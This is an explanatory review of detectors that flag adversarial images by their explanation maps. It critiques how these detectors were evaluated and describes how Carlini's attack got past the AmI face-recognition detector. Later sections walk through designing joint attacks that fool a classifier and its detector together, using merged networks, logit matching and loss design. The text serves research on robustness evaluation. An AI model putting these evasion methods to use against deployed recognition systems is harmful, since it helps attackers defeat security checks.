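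The change of label also affects the explanation, because a detector explains the class that the model predicts. Leave-one-out with a black mask gave the three-pixel cat scores of 1.0, −1.2 and 0.6 for "cat". After FGSM the label is "dog", and the scores for "dog" are −0.8, 1.5 and −0.5, so the evidence against the label (1.3) nearly cancels the evidence for it (1.5). A more typical dog in this model, say $(0.2, 0.8, 0.3)$, has scores of −0.4, 2.4 and −0.3, with only 0.7 against and 2.4 for. A detector could learn that difference, but it would probably flag the clean cat too, which has 1.2 against and 1.6 for because it also lies close to the boundary between the classes.

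The detector does not have the original image. Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *ExAD* that it doesn't have the image's original class either, so it can only check whether the explanation is normal for the predicted class, not whether the explanation has changed.

Researchers have offered different reasons why the explanation of an attacked input should look unusual. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, assume that a network relies partly on robust features, such as a car's wheels, and partly on fragile patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can alter. An attack mostly changes the fragile patterns, so the explanation should show that the wrong label depends on them. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the model's decision surface. Wang and colleagues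 expect the important pixels to lie on the object in a clean photograph and elsewhere in an attacked one.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an attack keeps changing the pixels with large gradients until those gradients are small. This argument is less convincing, because PGD's sign step moves every pixel by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, and cross-entropy doesn't reward the attacker for making a logit's gradient smaller.

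The experiments also differ on what an abnormal explanation looks like. Yang and colleagues found more widely spread scores on attacked images, while Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, found smaller scores. Both results can be right, because the two groups used different attribution methods, networks and attacks. But the results make it doubtful that adversarial examples share one signature that any explanation would reveal.

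### From the image to the verdict

Fidel and colleagues apply SHAP to the network's penultimate layer instead of the pixels, because the neurons there respond to high-level features. SHAP gives each neuron one score per class. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each image gets a list of 640 scores, which they call its signature. A small neural network, trained on the signatures of clean and attacked images, decides whether a new image is adversarial. In one example, five rows stand out in the signatures of clean cars. The signature of an attacked car that the network labels "cat" keeps two of the five and has part of the pattern typical of cats.

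ML-LOO, the detector by Yang and colleagues, starts with leave-one-out scores. Computing them for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 passes through the network, one for the intact image and one for each masked input. The basic version of the detector then compares the interquartile range of the scores (the 75th percentile minus the 25th) with a threshold.

An invented example with eight pixels and two classes shows what this number measures. Masking each pixel lowers the predicted class's lead, in logits, by the amount in the left-hand column. These amounts are the same for both images, but the clean image starts with a lead of 3 (a probability of 95%) and the attacked one with 0.4 (60%).

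| Fall in the lead when masked | Leave-one-out score, clean image | Leave-one-out score, attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.072 | 0.244 |
| 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.149 |
| 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.008 | −0.047 |
| −0.4 | −0.015 | −0.091 |
| −0.8 | −0.026 | −0.170 |

With eight scores, the 25th percentile is the second smallest and the 75th is the sixth smallest. The interquartile range is therefore $0.022 - (-0.015) = 0.037$ for the clean image and $0.099 - (-0.091) = 0.190$ for the attacked one, so a threshold of 0.1 separates the two images.

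The pixels affect the logits equally in both images. The scores differ only because of the softmax, which responds most strongly when the classes are nearly tied, so in this example the spread of the scores indirectly measures confidence. If the attacker continues until "dog" leads by 3, the attacked image gets exactly the scores in the clean column and passes the detector. The detector also wrongly flags a clean image whose top class leads by only 0.4.

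Yang and colleagues report the same weakness in real networks. The interquartile range works for adversarial examples near the decision boundary but fails for those that the model classifies with high confidence. They therefore extended the method to several layers. They reason that an attacked image drifts away from the original gradually as it passes through the network, so neurons in the middle layers may still show uncertainty when the output does not. The full ML-LOO also computes leave-one-out scores for these neurons, which needs no extra passes through the network, and measures the spread of each neuron's scores. A logistic regression fitted to clean and attacked images then uses these spreads to classify an image as clean or attacked.

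X-Ensemble, by Wang and colleagues, uses five sub-detectors, each an image-recognition network. One takes the image itself as input, and the other four take attribution maps from the input gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores backwards much as DI-AA's method does. Each sub-detector classifies the input as clean, attacked under an L2 budget, or attacked under an L∞ budget. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, combines their five outputs into one decision.

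X-Ensemble tries to repair a suspicious image rather than reject it. It adds random noise to about half of the pixels with the highest attribution and classifies the result with a retrained version of the classifier. To support this approach, Wang and colleagues set the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients to zero and found that the success rate of three attacks fell from 100% to between 64% and 67%. They give no figure for erasing 5% of the pixels at random, which would have shown whether the gradients had located the changes made by the attack.

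ExAD also combines several explanation methods, some based on gradients and others on rules for passing the output's score backwards. It has a separate detector for every pair of class and method. If the classifier labels an image "shirt", every shirt detector checks the map from its method, and ExAD rejects the image if any of them flags it. An attacker therefore has to evade them all. This rule can also raise the false positive rate. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of clean images, ExAD rejects between 1% and 5% of clean images, depending on how much the errors overlap.

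Vardhan and colleagues built two kinds of detector. One learns from clean and attacked images, and the other learns from clean images alone, so it doesn't depend on any particular attack. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) also uses only clean images. It trains a network for each class to reconstruct normal gradient maps, and flags maps that the network reconstructs badly. All its experiments use MNIST. AmI, a detector for face recognition only, looks for the neurons that matter to individual facial attributes.

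### Results when the attacker is unaware of the detector

The experiments below mostly use a zero-knowledge attacker who has full access to the classifier. Wang and colleagues call this setting "grey-box", while Vardhan and colleagues call it "blackbox". Some of the papers report only the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

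| Detector | Images | Attacks | Result | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP signatures | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD, C&W and others | AUC of 0.97 on both | Detection "high" for most attacks at 5% |
| ML-LOO | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | FGSM, PGD, C&W, DeepFool, JSMA, Boundary Attack | 82–99% detected (CIFAR-10, ResNet) | 5% |
| X-Ensemble | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD, C&W, DeepFool, DDN | AUC of 0.98–1.00 | AUC only |
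| ExAD | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | JSMA, two iterative forms of FGSM, C&W in three norms | Over 98% detected | Under 1.1% |

C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation, usually in the L2 norm. DeepFool, DDN and Boundary Attack also keep the L2 norm small, and JSMA changes as few pixels as it can. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes.

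A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when its false-positive rate is kept low. For C&W on one CIFAR-100 network, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.967, about the same as the SHAP signatures. It caught 70% of the adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 33% at 1%. Attacks are rare in most applications, so the 1% rate is closer to what a user would need. The AUCs for SHAP signatures and X-Ensemble don't show how many adversarial examples they would catch at that rate.

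ML-LOO's results for the other CIFAR-100 network, a DenseNet, are also unreliable. For all four detectors in the comparison, the figures for C&W, PGD and FGSM match those for JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary Attack to the last digit, so at least one set must be a copying error.

Saito and Wang tested a simpler detector on larger photographs. They computed a SHAP version of integrated gradients for the pixels of 10,000 ImageNet images and their attacked copies, and gave the scores to a standard classifier. A random forest sorted the held-out images with 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it therefore wrongly flagged at most about 0.4% of the clean ones. In the one pair of images they show, the network classifies the clean photograph as an elephant and the attacked copy as a ping-pong ball, both with 99% confidence. A difference in confidence therefore cannot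 explain the difference between that pair's scores, although it can in the eight-pixel example. But all the attacks were versions of iterative FGSM with the same step size, and a detector can do very well by learning patterns specific to one attack.

The separate results for X-Ensemble's sub-detectors show when explanations help. On CIFAR-10, the sub-detector that uses only the image had an AUC of at least 0.98 for FGSM and PGD, while the one that uses the plain gradient had between 0.88 and 0.99. These attacks add a faint texture to the whole image, and no explanation was needed to detect them. Explanations did help with the L2 attacks, which are subtler. For DeepFool, the AUC was 0.83 with the image alone and 0.99 with guided backpropagation.

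X-Ensemble did worse against an attacker with less knowledge. When Wang and colleagues built adversarial examples on a substitute network and kept those that also fooled the real network, the AUC for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.8. Fewer of these attacks succeed, but the traces the detector had learned seem to be partly specific to attacks computed on the real network.

### Attacks that the detector was not trained on

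All four designs have at least one version that learns from examples of attacks, so their designers asked how well they would detect new attacks. The clearest results are for ML-LOO. The table shows the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that it caught at a false-positive rate of 5%, first after training on the same attack and then after training on C&W alone.

| Attack | What it keeps small | Trained on the same attack | Trained on C&W |
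|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | L2 length | 96 | 96 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 length | 99 | 97 |
| JSMA | Number of pixels | 82 | 91 |
| PGD | L∞ | 98 | 48 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 99 | 14 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that all the detectors they compared can detect unknown attacks, including L∞ ones, when trained on C&W. For FGSM, the oldest and simplest of the attacks, the evidence is an AUC of 0.80. At a 5% false-positive rate, ML-LOO missed 86% of the FGSM images, more than any of the three rival detectors did.

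Wang and colleagues found the same divide between norms. A version of X-Ensemble's detector trained only on FGSM detected PGD on CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but its AUC for C&W and DDN was 0.49, no better than guessing. A version trained only on DeepFool detected C&W and DDN well, but its AUC for PGD was 0.39 to 0.50. After training on both FGSM and DeepFool, the detector had AUCs of 0.98 or more for all the L2 and L∞ attacks. Its AUC was 0.83 for an attack in neither group, which changes only three pixels.

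Fidel and colleagues tested their SHAP-signature detector by removing one attack at a time from the training data and measuring how well the detector recognised it. The AUC hardly changed (0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST), and they take this as evidence that their method captures an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. But each time they removed only one combination of algorithm and norm. When they left out PGD under an L2 budget, for instance, the training data could still contain PGD under an L∞ budget and other L2 attacks. They never tested the detector on an attack unrelated to those in the training data, which is where ML-LOO and X-Ensemble failed.

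An attack can also be new to a detector because of its settings. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on C&W examples of mixed confidence, then tested it on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate. It caught 94% of high-confidence examples, 42% of mixed ones and only 21% of low-confidence ones. The rival detectors did worse, catching at most 17% of the mixed examples. So extending the method to several layers solved the problem of high confidence but made detection worse for examples near the boundary, which the original idea had been good at catching. An attacker can choose the confidence by changing one number in the loss.

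### Attackers who know about the detector

A new attack that ignores the detector is still a zero-knowledge attack. It tests whether the detector has learned something general about how existing attacks behave. A defence-aware attacker writes a new loss to remove whatever signs of an attack the detector has learned to recognise, so good results on unseen attacks don't predict how well the detector will do against this attacker.

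Fidel and colleagues did not test their SHAP signatures against such an attacker. Like Saito and Wang, they leave this test to future work. They remark that the attack would not be trivial, because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, since only one linear layer and the softmax separate the penultimate layer from the output. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the input and its average, the same formula that gave the mid-grey scores for the three-pixel cat. That formula has a simple derivative, so an attacker could probably use it as a stand-in for the real computation, much as one can compute a gradient while ignoring a rounding step.

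The conference version of the ML-LOO paper adds a test in which the attacker has complete access to the detector. Yang and colleagues describe the result as "competitive performance". This compares ML-LOO with other detectors, so ML-LOO could still miss most attacks if the others are also weak.

Wang and colleagues ran two tests on X-Ensemble. They assumed that nobody could attack a random forest directly, so they attacked single sub-detectors and checked whether the examples also got past the whole ensemble. Between 26% and 45% did, and only about 10% of those also fooled the classifier. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to fool both the ensemble and the classifier. But these examples seem to have been aimed only at a sub-detector, in which case there was no reason for them to change the classifier's label.

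Attacks on the sub-detectors themselves succeeded 98% of the time against the one that looks at the image and 98% against the one that uses integrated gradients, but only 63% to 69% of the time against those that use the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. Gradient masking is a more likely explanation for the lower figures than the one Wang and colleagues give, which is that such sub-detectors are more robust than classifiers. The network consists of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. It is therefore linear in patches, and within each patch the gradient of a logit is constant, as it is everywhere in the toy model. To alter a gradient map, the attacker needs to know how the map changes with each pixel, but the calculated change is zero. The integrated gradients map does change, because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's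 distance from the baseline. An attacker can avoid the zeros by replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve while computing the attack.

Their other test is a proper joint attack, which looks for an image that the classifier mislabels and the sub-detectors accept as clean. It leaves out the LRP sub-detector because the calculation would need a second derivative that LRP doesn't have. X-Ensemble kept 87–90% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 67–71% on CIFAR-10 and 72–83% on twenty classes of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues attribute these figures to the difficulty of fooling every component at once.

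Their own results for unaware attackers contradict this. Targeted PGD reduced the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62% when it ignored the detector and to 67% when it took the detector into account. Knowledge of the detector lowered the accuracy in four of the nine combinations of attack and dataset, made no difference in two and raised it in three. This knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, because the attacker is free to ignore it. When a defence-aware attack does worse than a naive one, it has usually failed for technical reasons, and here the missing gradients are an obvious candidate.

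The joint attack also had only a targeted version. Ordinary untargeted PGD, which used no knowledge of the defence, reduced X-Ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 41%. The upper estimate of its robustness at this budget is therefore 41%, not 67%. The detector identifies these images almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), so most of the loss must come from the repair step, which often fails to restore the right label.

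Vardhan and colleagues gave defence-aware attackers more attention from the start. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can steer an explanation towards a chosen map, so they expected a single explanation method to fail. They tested ExAD, which uses an ensemble of methods, against images optimised to fool the classifier and to give a normal map under one of those methods. ExAD still detected over 88% of these images on average across the three datasets.

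ExAD borrows an idea from software security, where a system can run several variants of a program so that no single exploit can break them all. Explanation methods are not separate in this way, because they all describe the same network with the same weights. Vardhan and colleagues found that examples that fooled one gradient-based method were more likely to fool the other, and the methods that pass scores backwards by rules showed the same pattern. ExAD's protection comes from the differences between these two families of methods.

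The 88% therefore applies to an attacker who targets only one method. Vardhan and colleagues say that targeting all the methods at once is considerably harder. This is plausible because each method adds a term to the loss, and the terms may conflict. But a knowledgeable attacker would choose that attack, and an average over three datasets is also a poor guide to the worst case.

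## How the AmI face-recognition detector was broken and re-examined

The designers of X-Ensemble and ExAD tested their own detectors, but outsiders tested AmI. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced this face-recognition detector at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where the paper was among the top 3% of submissions. A few months later Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, published an attack that got past it every time. In 2023 another group replied that AmI would have caught the attack with a different setting.

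### Finding the neurons for a nose

Tao and colleagues start with a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. After a C&W attack, the face-recognition network VGG-Face identifies her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth look unchanged, so the new label can hardly depend on them. Tao and colleagues conclude that it depends on neurons whose activity people can't interpret, and that a detector should check whether the network is using recognisable features.

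AmI looks for the neurons tied to the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. For the nose, it replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and keeps the neurons whose values change by more than the median for their layer. It also pastes the original nose onto other faces and keeps the neurons whose values change by no more than the median. A neuron that passes both tests in a majority vote over ten photographs is a "witness" for the nose. The first test excludes neurons that hardly react to anything, and the second excludes neurons that react to any change in the picture.

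At most 19 witnesses remain for any one feature in each layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons. They carry information about the features, since a small classifier that used only their values detected whether a feature was present with at least 93.5% accuracy on test images from one dataset and at least 84.5% on those from another.

But this doesn't show that an attack leaves the witnesses unchanged. A gradient attack changes whatever moves the output towards the wrong label, and that can include the neurons for the nose.

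### Strengthening and weakening

AmI next makes an altered copy of the network, without retraining it. In each layer, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' values. If a neuron that is not a witness has a value $v$ above $\mu$, AmI weakens it to

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\,v.$$

It strengthens every witness to

$$v' = c\,v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\right)v,$$

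where min is the smallest value. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 100, $c$ to 1.15 and $\beta$ to 60. They chose $c$ and $\beta$ using 100 clean photographs.

Suppose the witnesses in a layer have a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a minimum of 1. A witness value of 4 rises to 4.8. A non-witness value of 3 falls only to 2.97, and even one of 12 falls only to 10.9. These changes are modest, but AmI makes them layer by layer, so each layer also receives altered values from the one before.

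In the altered network's pooling layers, which shrink the picture as it passes through, AmI also trims the edges of the non-witness neurons' activation maps and stretches the rest back to the original size. A map of 28 by 28 values loses a border two values wide, and the remaining 24 by 24 values are stretched back to 28 by 28.

AmI runs each photograph through both networks and rejects it if they identify different people. Strengthening the facial features should not change the answer if the original network used them to recognise the face, but should change it if the label came from something else.

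### The reported detection rates

Tao and colleagues generated 100 adversarial examples for each attack and target setting. On average, AmI caught 94% of them. It wrongly rejected 9.9% of clean photographs from the main dataset and 9.0% from another. Feature squeezing, a detector that compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, caught 55% and wrongly rejected 23%.

The table gives the percentages that AmI rejected and the results of weakening or strengthening alone. Ranges appear where Tao and colleagues tried two choices of target. BIM is an iterative form of FGSM.

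| Input | AmI | Weakening alone | Strengthening alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 97–98 | 94–97 | 8–19 |
| Patch shaped like glasses | 85 | 71–76 | 16–19 |
| C&W, few pixels changed | 91–95 | 83–89 | 90–94 |
| C&W, small L2 length | 99 | 97–99 | 97–100 |
| C&W, small L∞ | 97–100 | 96–97 | 76–87 |
| FGSM | 91 | 86 | 46 |
| BIM | 90 | 87 | 41 |
| Clean photographs | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2.3 |

Strengthening the witnesses is the part of AmI most closely tied to interpretability, yet on its own it missed most of the patches. A reviewer asked why in the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), since raising one group should do much the same as lowering the other if only the balance between witnesses and other neurons matters. A possible answer is that the "weakening" results also include the trimming and stretching. The table therefore can't show how much of the detection comes from suppressing uninterpretable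 neurons and how much comes from disturbing the activation maps.

Other results suggest that AmI's choice of neurons matters little for detection. When Tao and colleagues left out the witnesses for one feature at a time, the detection rate mostly fell by less than 5 points, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the false-positive rate rose from 9.9% to between 18% and 27%. A version that chose neurons only by replacing features, without the check that pastes the same feature onto other faces, still caught 76% to 100% of the attacks, with 20% false positives. Choosing neurons carefully seems to matter mainly for avoiding false positives on clean faces. Many ways of disturbing the network changed the labels of attacked images, as expected if those images lay close to a decision boundary.

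An attacker can avoid this by raising the confidence of the adversarial example. In the version of the C&W loss used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the attack minimises

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\right),$$

where $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. With $\kappa = 0$ there is nothing more to gain once $t$ has drawn level with the next class. With $\kappa = 10$ the attack continues until $t$ leads by 10. If altering the network shifts the lead by 2, the label of an image with a lead of 0.1 may change, but the label of one with a lead of 10 won't.

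### Carlini's attack

The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is one word, "No." The AmI paper gives no perturbation budget and no threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, so Carlini had to find out what AmI was meant to withstand before he could test it. AmI's designers told him privately that they had meant an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels. Carlini notes that this is only about a third of the usual budget.

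Three of the seven attacks in AmI's own results fall outside this budget, because the two patch attacks and the version of C&W that changes few pixels put no such limit on how far a pixel may move. Carlini kept to the budget anyway. In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker should do so because breaking a defence with a larger perturbation than its designers allowed may be useful to know about, but does not refute the designers' claim.

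Carlini attacked AmI without designing a loss function to fool it. He picked a wrong identity at random and used only the original network to make a high-confidence adversarial example for that identity. He then checked whether the altered network gave the same wrong answer, and started again if it did not. He eventually succeeded every time, with a median of 25 attempts. AmI therefore detected 0% of the final images, while it wrongly rejects 9.9% of clean ones. Carlini does not say how many faces he attacked, but the difference between 0% detection and the reported rate of about 94% is too large to blame on an unlucky sample.

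The two rates are compatible, though. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7% per attempt, so an attacker limited to one attempt would nearly always fail. The chance of success would rise to about 13% within five attempts and 94% within 100. An attacker with a copy of both networks can make these attempts in private and submit only the image that works. An attacker who had to test each image on the real system might set off a couple of dozen alarms first, and a system that locked after five failures would stop most such attackers.

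However, the lock would provide that protection, and AmI's designers did not claim to need one. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the system, and that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. By that standard, requiring 25 attempts slows the attacker but is not a defence.

Carlini calls his attack "defense-oblivious". The term fits how he made each image, since AmI had no influence on the gradient steps, but it fits less well how he chose which image to keep, because an attacker who had never heard of AmI wouldn't know to check the altered network. Still, the attack is much weaker than one that searches for an image that fools both networks together. Carlini says he stopped there because a weak attack was enough to show that the defence failed, and because AmI's code used Caffe, an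 older deep-learning framework that he did not want to work with. He expected a defence-aware attack to need far less effort and succeed just as often, but he did not run one.

His result also covers only untargeted attacks. Each attempt aimed at a random identity, and a match to any wrong person counted as a success. This is enough for someone who wants to avoid recognition, but it doesn't show that the same method could get the attacker identified as a particular colleague, which might take many more attempts or a better attack.

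### The reply with different settings

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, tried to reproduce both the original results and Carlini's. They found that AmI depends heavily on its hyperparameters, the settings its designers fix in advance. They concluded that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack with different settings.

Under the strengthening formula, a smaller $\beta$ raises the witnesses' values more. In the invented layer above, the witness with a value of 4 rises to 4.8 when $\beta$ is 60, but it would rise to 6.4 if $\beta$ were 5. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the altered network less like the original, so the two should disagree more often about every kind of photograph, attacked or not. A new setting has to be judged by how many ordinary faces AmI rejects as well as how many attacks it catches, because a detector that rejected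 every photograph would catch all of Carlini's images. Tao and colleagues measured the 9.9% rejection rate for ordinary faces at $\beta = 60$, so it can't be used for a new setting.

A new setting also needs new attacks, because there is no particular reason to expect an image that Carlini's procedure selected for passing one altered network to pass another. The procedure keeps trying until the two networks agree, so a fair test would run it against the newly altered network and count the attempts. The new setting would be a real improvement if the median rose from 25 to several thousand while AmI still accepted most clean faces, but a rise to 30 would mean the attack worked about as well as before.

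When they extended the study in 2025, they reported that the results also depend on the deep-learning framework and the operating system, which they presented as a limit on AmI's practical use. Dependence on the framework is plausible because Tao and colleagues built AmI on a Caffe model and later added a PyTorch version, and even small numerical differences between versions can change the label of an image near a decision boundary. A different operating system could have the same effect if it changes how the software rounds numbers. A detection rate measured on one computer may therefore not hold on another.

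### Settings, false positives and secrets

AmI outputs only a yes or no, but $\beta$ acts as a threshold, because lowering it makes the two networks differ more and should lead AmI to reject more inputs. A fair comparison would plot an ROC curve over different values of $\beta$, with new attacks made against each one. The year before AmI appeared, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* had recommended reporting detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. AmI's published false-positive rate was about ten times that. At an office entrance that checks 1,000 employees a day, it would wrongly turn away about 99.

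The three NeurIPS reviewers asked about the choice of facial features, the amount of human labelling and some loose wording. None asked for a perturbation budget or a test against an attacker who knew about AmI. If the paper had stated a budget and how much the attacker knew, Carlini would not have needed to ask the designers what they meant, and readers could have seen that all seven attacks in the results were designed without regard to the detector.

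A defender might still try to keep $\beta$ secret, so that an attacker would not know which altered network to check. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may have a secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. $\beta$ is easy to replace, but it is a single number, and only some of its values flag few enough clean faces to be usable. An attacker could build an altered network for each of several such values and keep only an image on which they all agree. That would take more attempts if the search still ignored the defence, but probably far fewer if its loss included the altered networks.

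## How an attack is designed to beat a classifier and a detector together

Carlini evaded the AmI detector without including it in his loss function. A joint attack does include the detector in its loss, and the right loss depends on the detector.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in this way. Tramèr and colleagues later described their full process for attacking thirteen defences, including failed attempts. Earlier papers had mostly shown only the final attack, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is one reason defenders so often test with an attack that broke some other defence. After reading a defence's paper and code, they start with the simplest loss that could beat it. If the attack fails, they find out why before adding anything. They needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defences.

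### Finding what the detector relies on

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) built a detector on principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from those whose weights vary most across the training images to those whose weights vary least. The last patterns had larger weights in attacked MNIST digits than in clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels at the border are almost always 0, and the last patterns consist mostly of border pixels. Ordinary attacks brighten those pixels slightly. An attack that doesn't change the weights of the last patterns evades the detector. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, there was no detectable difference between attacked and clean images even with ordinary attacks.

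A detector by Roth and colleagues (2019) relies on something less obvious. It measures how far the predicted class leads another class in logits, adds random noise to the image many times, and rejects the image if the average lead falls too far:

$$\text{score} = \text{lead without noise} - \text{average lead with noise}.$$

The numbers below are invented, with a rejection threshold of 2.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
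|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| C&W | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| PGD | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

The detector rejects both attacked images, but for different reasons. The C&W image lies just across the decision boundary, and noise pushes it back. PGD keeps raising the loss, so its image has a far larger lead than any clean image, and noise can reduce that lead by more. Tramèr and colleagues saw that an attack need not produce either property, and that an attacked image with an ordinary lead and ordinary resistance to noise would pass the detector.

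The attack took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|^2$, so that the logits of the adversarial image $x'$ matched those of $x_t$. The loss had no term for the detector. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at this budget. The logit-matching attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged its gradient over the random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate for clean images.

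Logit matching is a low-effort first attempt against any detector that depends on confidence, including the basic version of ML-LOO in the eight-pixel example. However, it is hard to match the logits of another class with a small perturbation when the network is adversarially trained, and Tramèr and colleagues expect that the attack would probably fail on a detector built around such a network.

### Treating the two models as one

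When the detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier. Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the classifier's logits, and let $d(x)$ be the detector's raw score, positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner define a combined network $G$ that keeps the $N$ logits and adds one more for a new class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (d(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j z_j.$$

If the highest logit is 5, for "dog", and $d$ is 0.2, the new logit is 6 and $G$ outputs "adversarial". If $d$ is −0.2, the new logit is 4 and $G$ outputs "dog". As long as the highest logit is positive, $G$ labels an image "dog" only if the classifier labels it "dog" and the detector accepts it. Fooling both is then an ordinary attack on a network with one extra class, so the C&W attack can run on $G$ without changes.

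A detector by Gong and colleagues (2017) caught 98% of C&W images on MNIST when the attack was not designed to evade it. The same attack succeeded every time when run on $G$, and the average L2 length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Metzen and colleagues (2017) attached their detector to the classifier's inner layers instead of the image, but this detector did no better. The attack needed perturbations 34% longer, which were still invisible.

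### Working out why an attempt failed

The merged network failed in one case. Feinman and colleagues (2017) proposed running the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, a technique called dropout, and rejecting an image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner put this measure of variation into $G$ in place of $d$, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. A defender who stopped testing at that point could have published the 60% detection rate as a result.

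The cause was that the variation is computed from the probabilities, not the logits, so it changes by several orders of magnitude during the search. The C&W attack uses a constant to balance the loss against the length of the perturbation, and no single constant works across that range. Carlini and Wagner therefore dropped the detector's formula and directly targeted what it was meant to measure, the variation between predictions. They fixed several copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and added up the ordinary loss for all of them. If every copy classifies the image as "dog", the predictions can't vary much. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

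Evading dropout required longer perturbations than evading any of the other nine defences. They were 1.8 times as long as usual on MNIST and about five times as long on CIFAR-10, where they were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break.

A loss can also fail because a higher value doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if it avoids this problem, and they found that several published attacks used inconsistent losses. One of these attacks targeted a defence by Yin and colleagues (2020), which has a separate detector for each class. If the classifier outputs "dog", only the dog detector has to accept the image. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. It could therefore raise the bird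 detector's score while the classifier's output was "dog".

Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to withstand attack because its designers seemed to have done everything right. Their attack picks a wrong class in advance, changes the image until the classifier favours that class by a small margin, and then raises only that class's detector score. It repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best image. At a 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

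The attack on Hu and colleagues' (2019) detector shows how effective a simple attack can be. The detector rejects an image if noise changes its predictions too much, or if a short attack needs too many steps to change its label. Passing both checks is hard because an image that resists noise usually lies far from the decision boundary, so changing its label takes more steps. Hu and colleagues tested the detector with an attack that minimised the sum of four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could lower all four at once, and suspected that the first term would dominate the others.

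They also noticed that the designers' PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with a loss based on the gap between logits, though the two usually differ by only a few points. The code left out the sign function, so the steps became tiny wherever the classifier was confident. Their own attack makes a high-confidence adversarial example, then searches along the straight line back to the original image for a point that fools both the classifier and the detector, without using a combined loss. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

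### The weighted sum and its λ

Most joint attacks are less specialised than these. They add the two goals together:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(x') + \lambda\, g(x') \quad \text{with } x' \text{ inside the budget } \epsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants, so the attacker lowers it. The detector gives the image a score $g$ and accepts it if $g$ is below 0. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector term counts relative to the label loss. The attacks in *GraphRectify* (2026), for example, still combine a classifier loss with a detector term.

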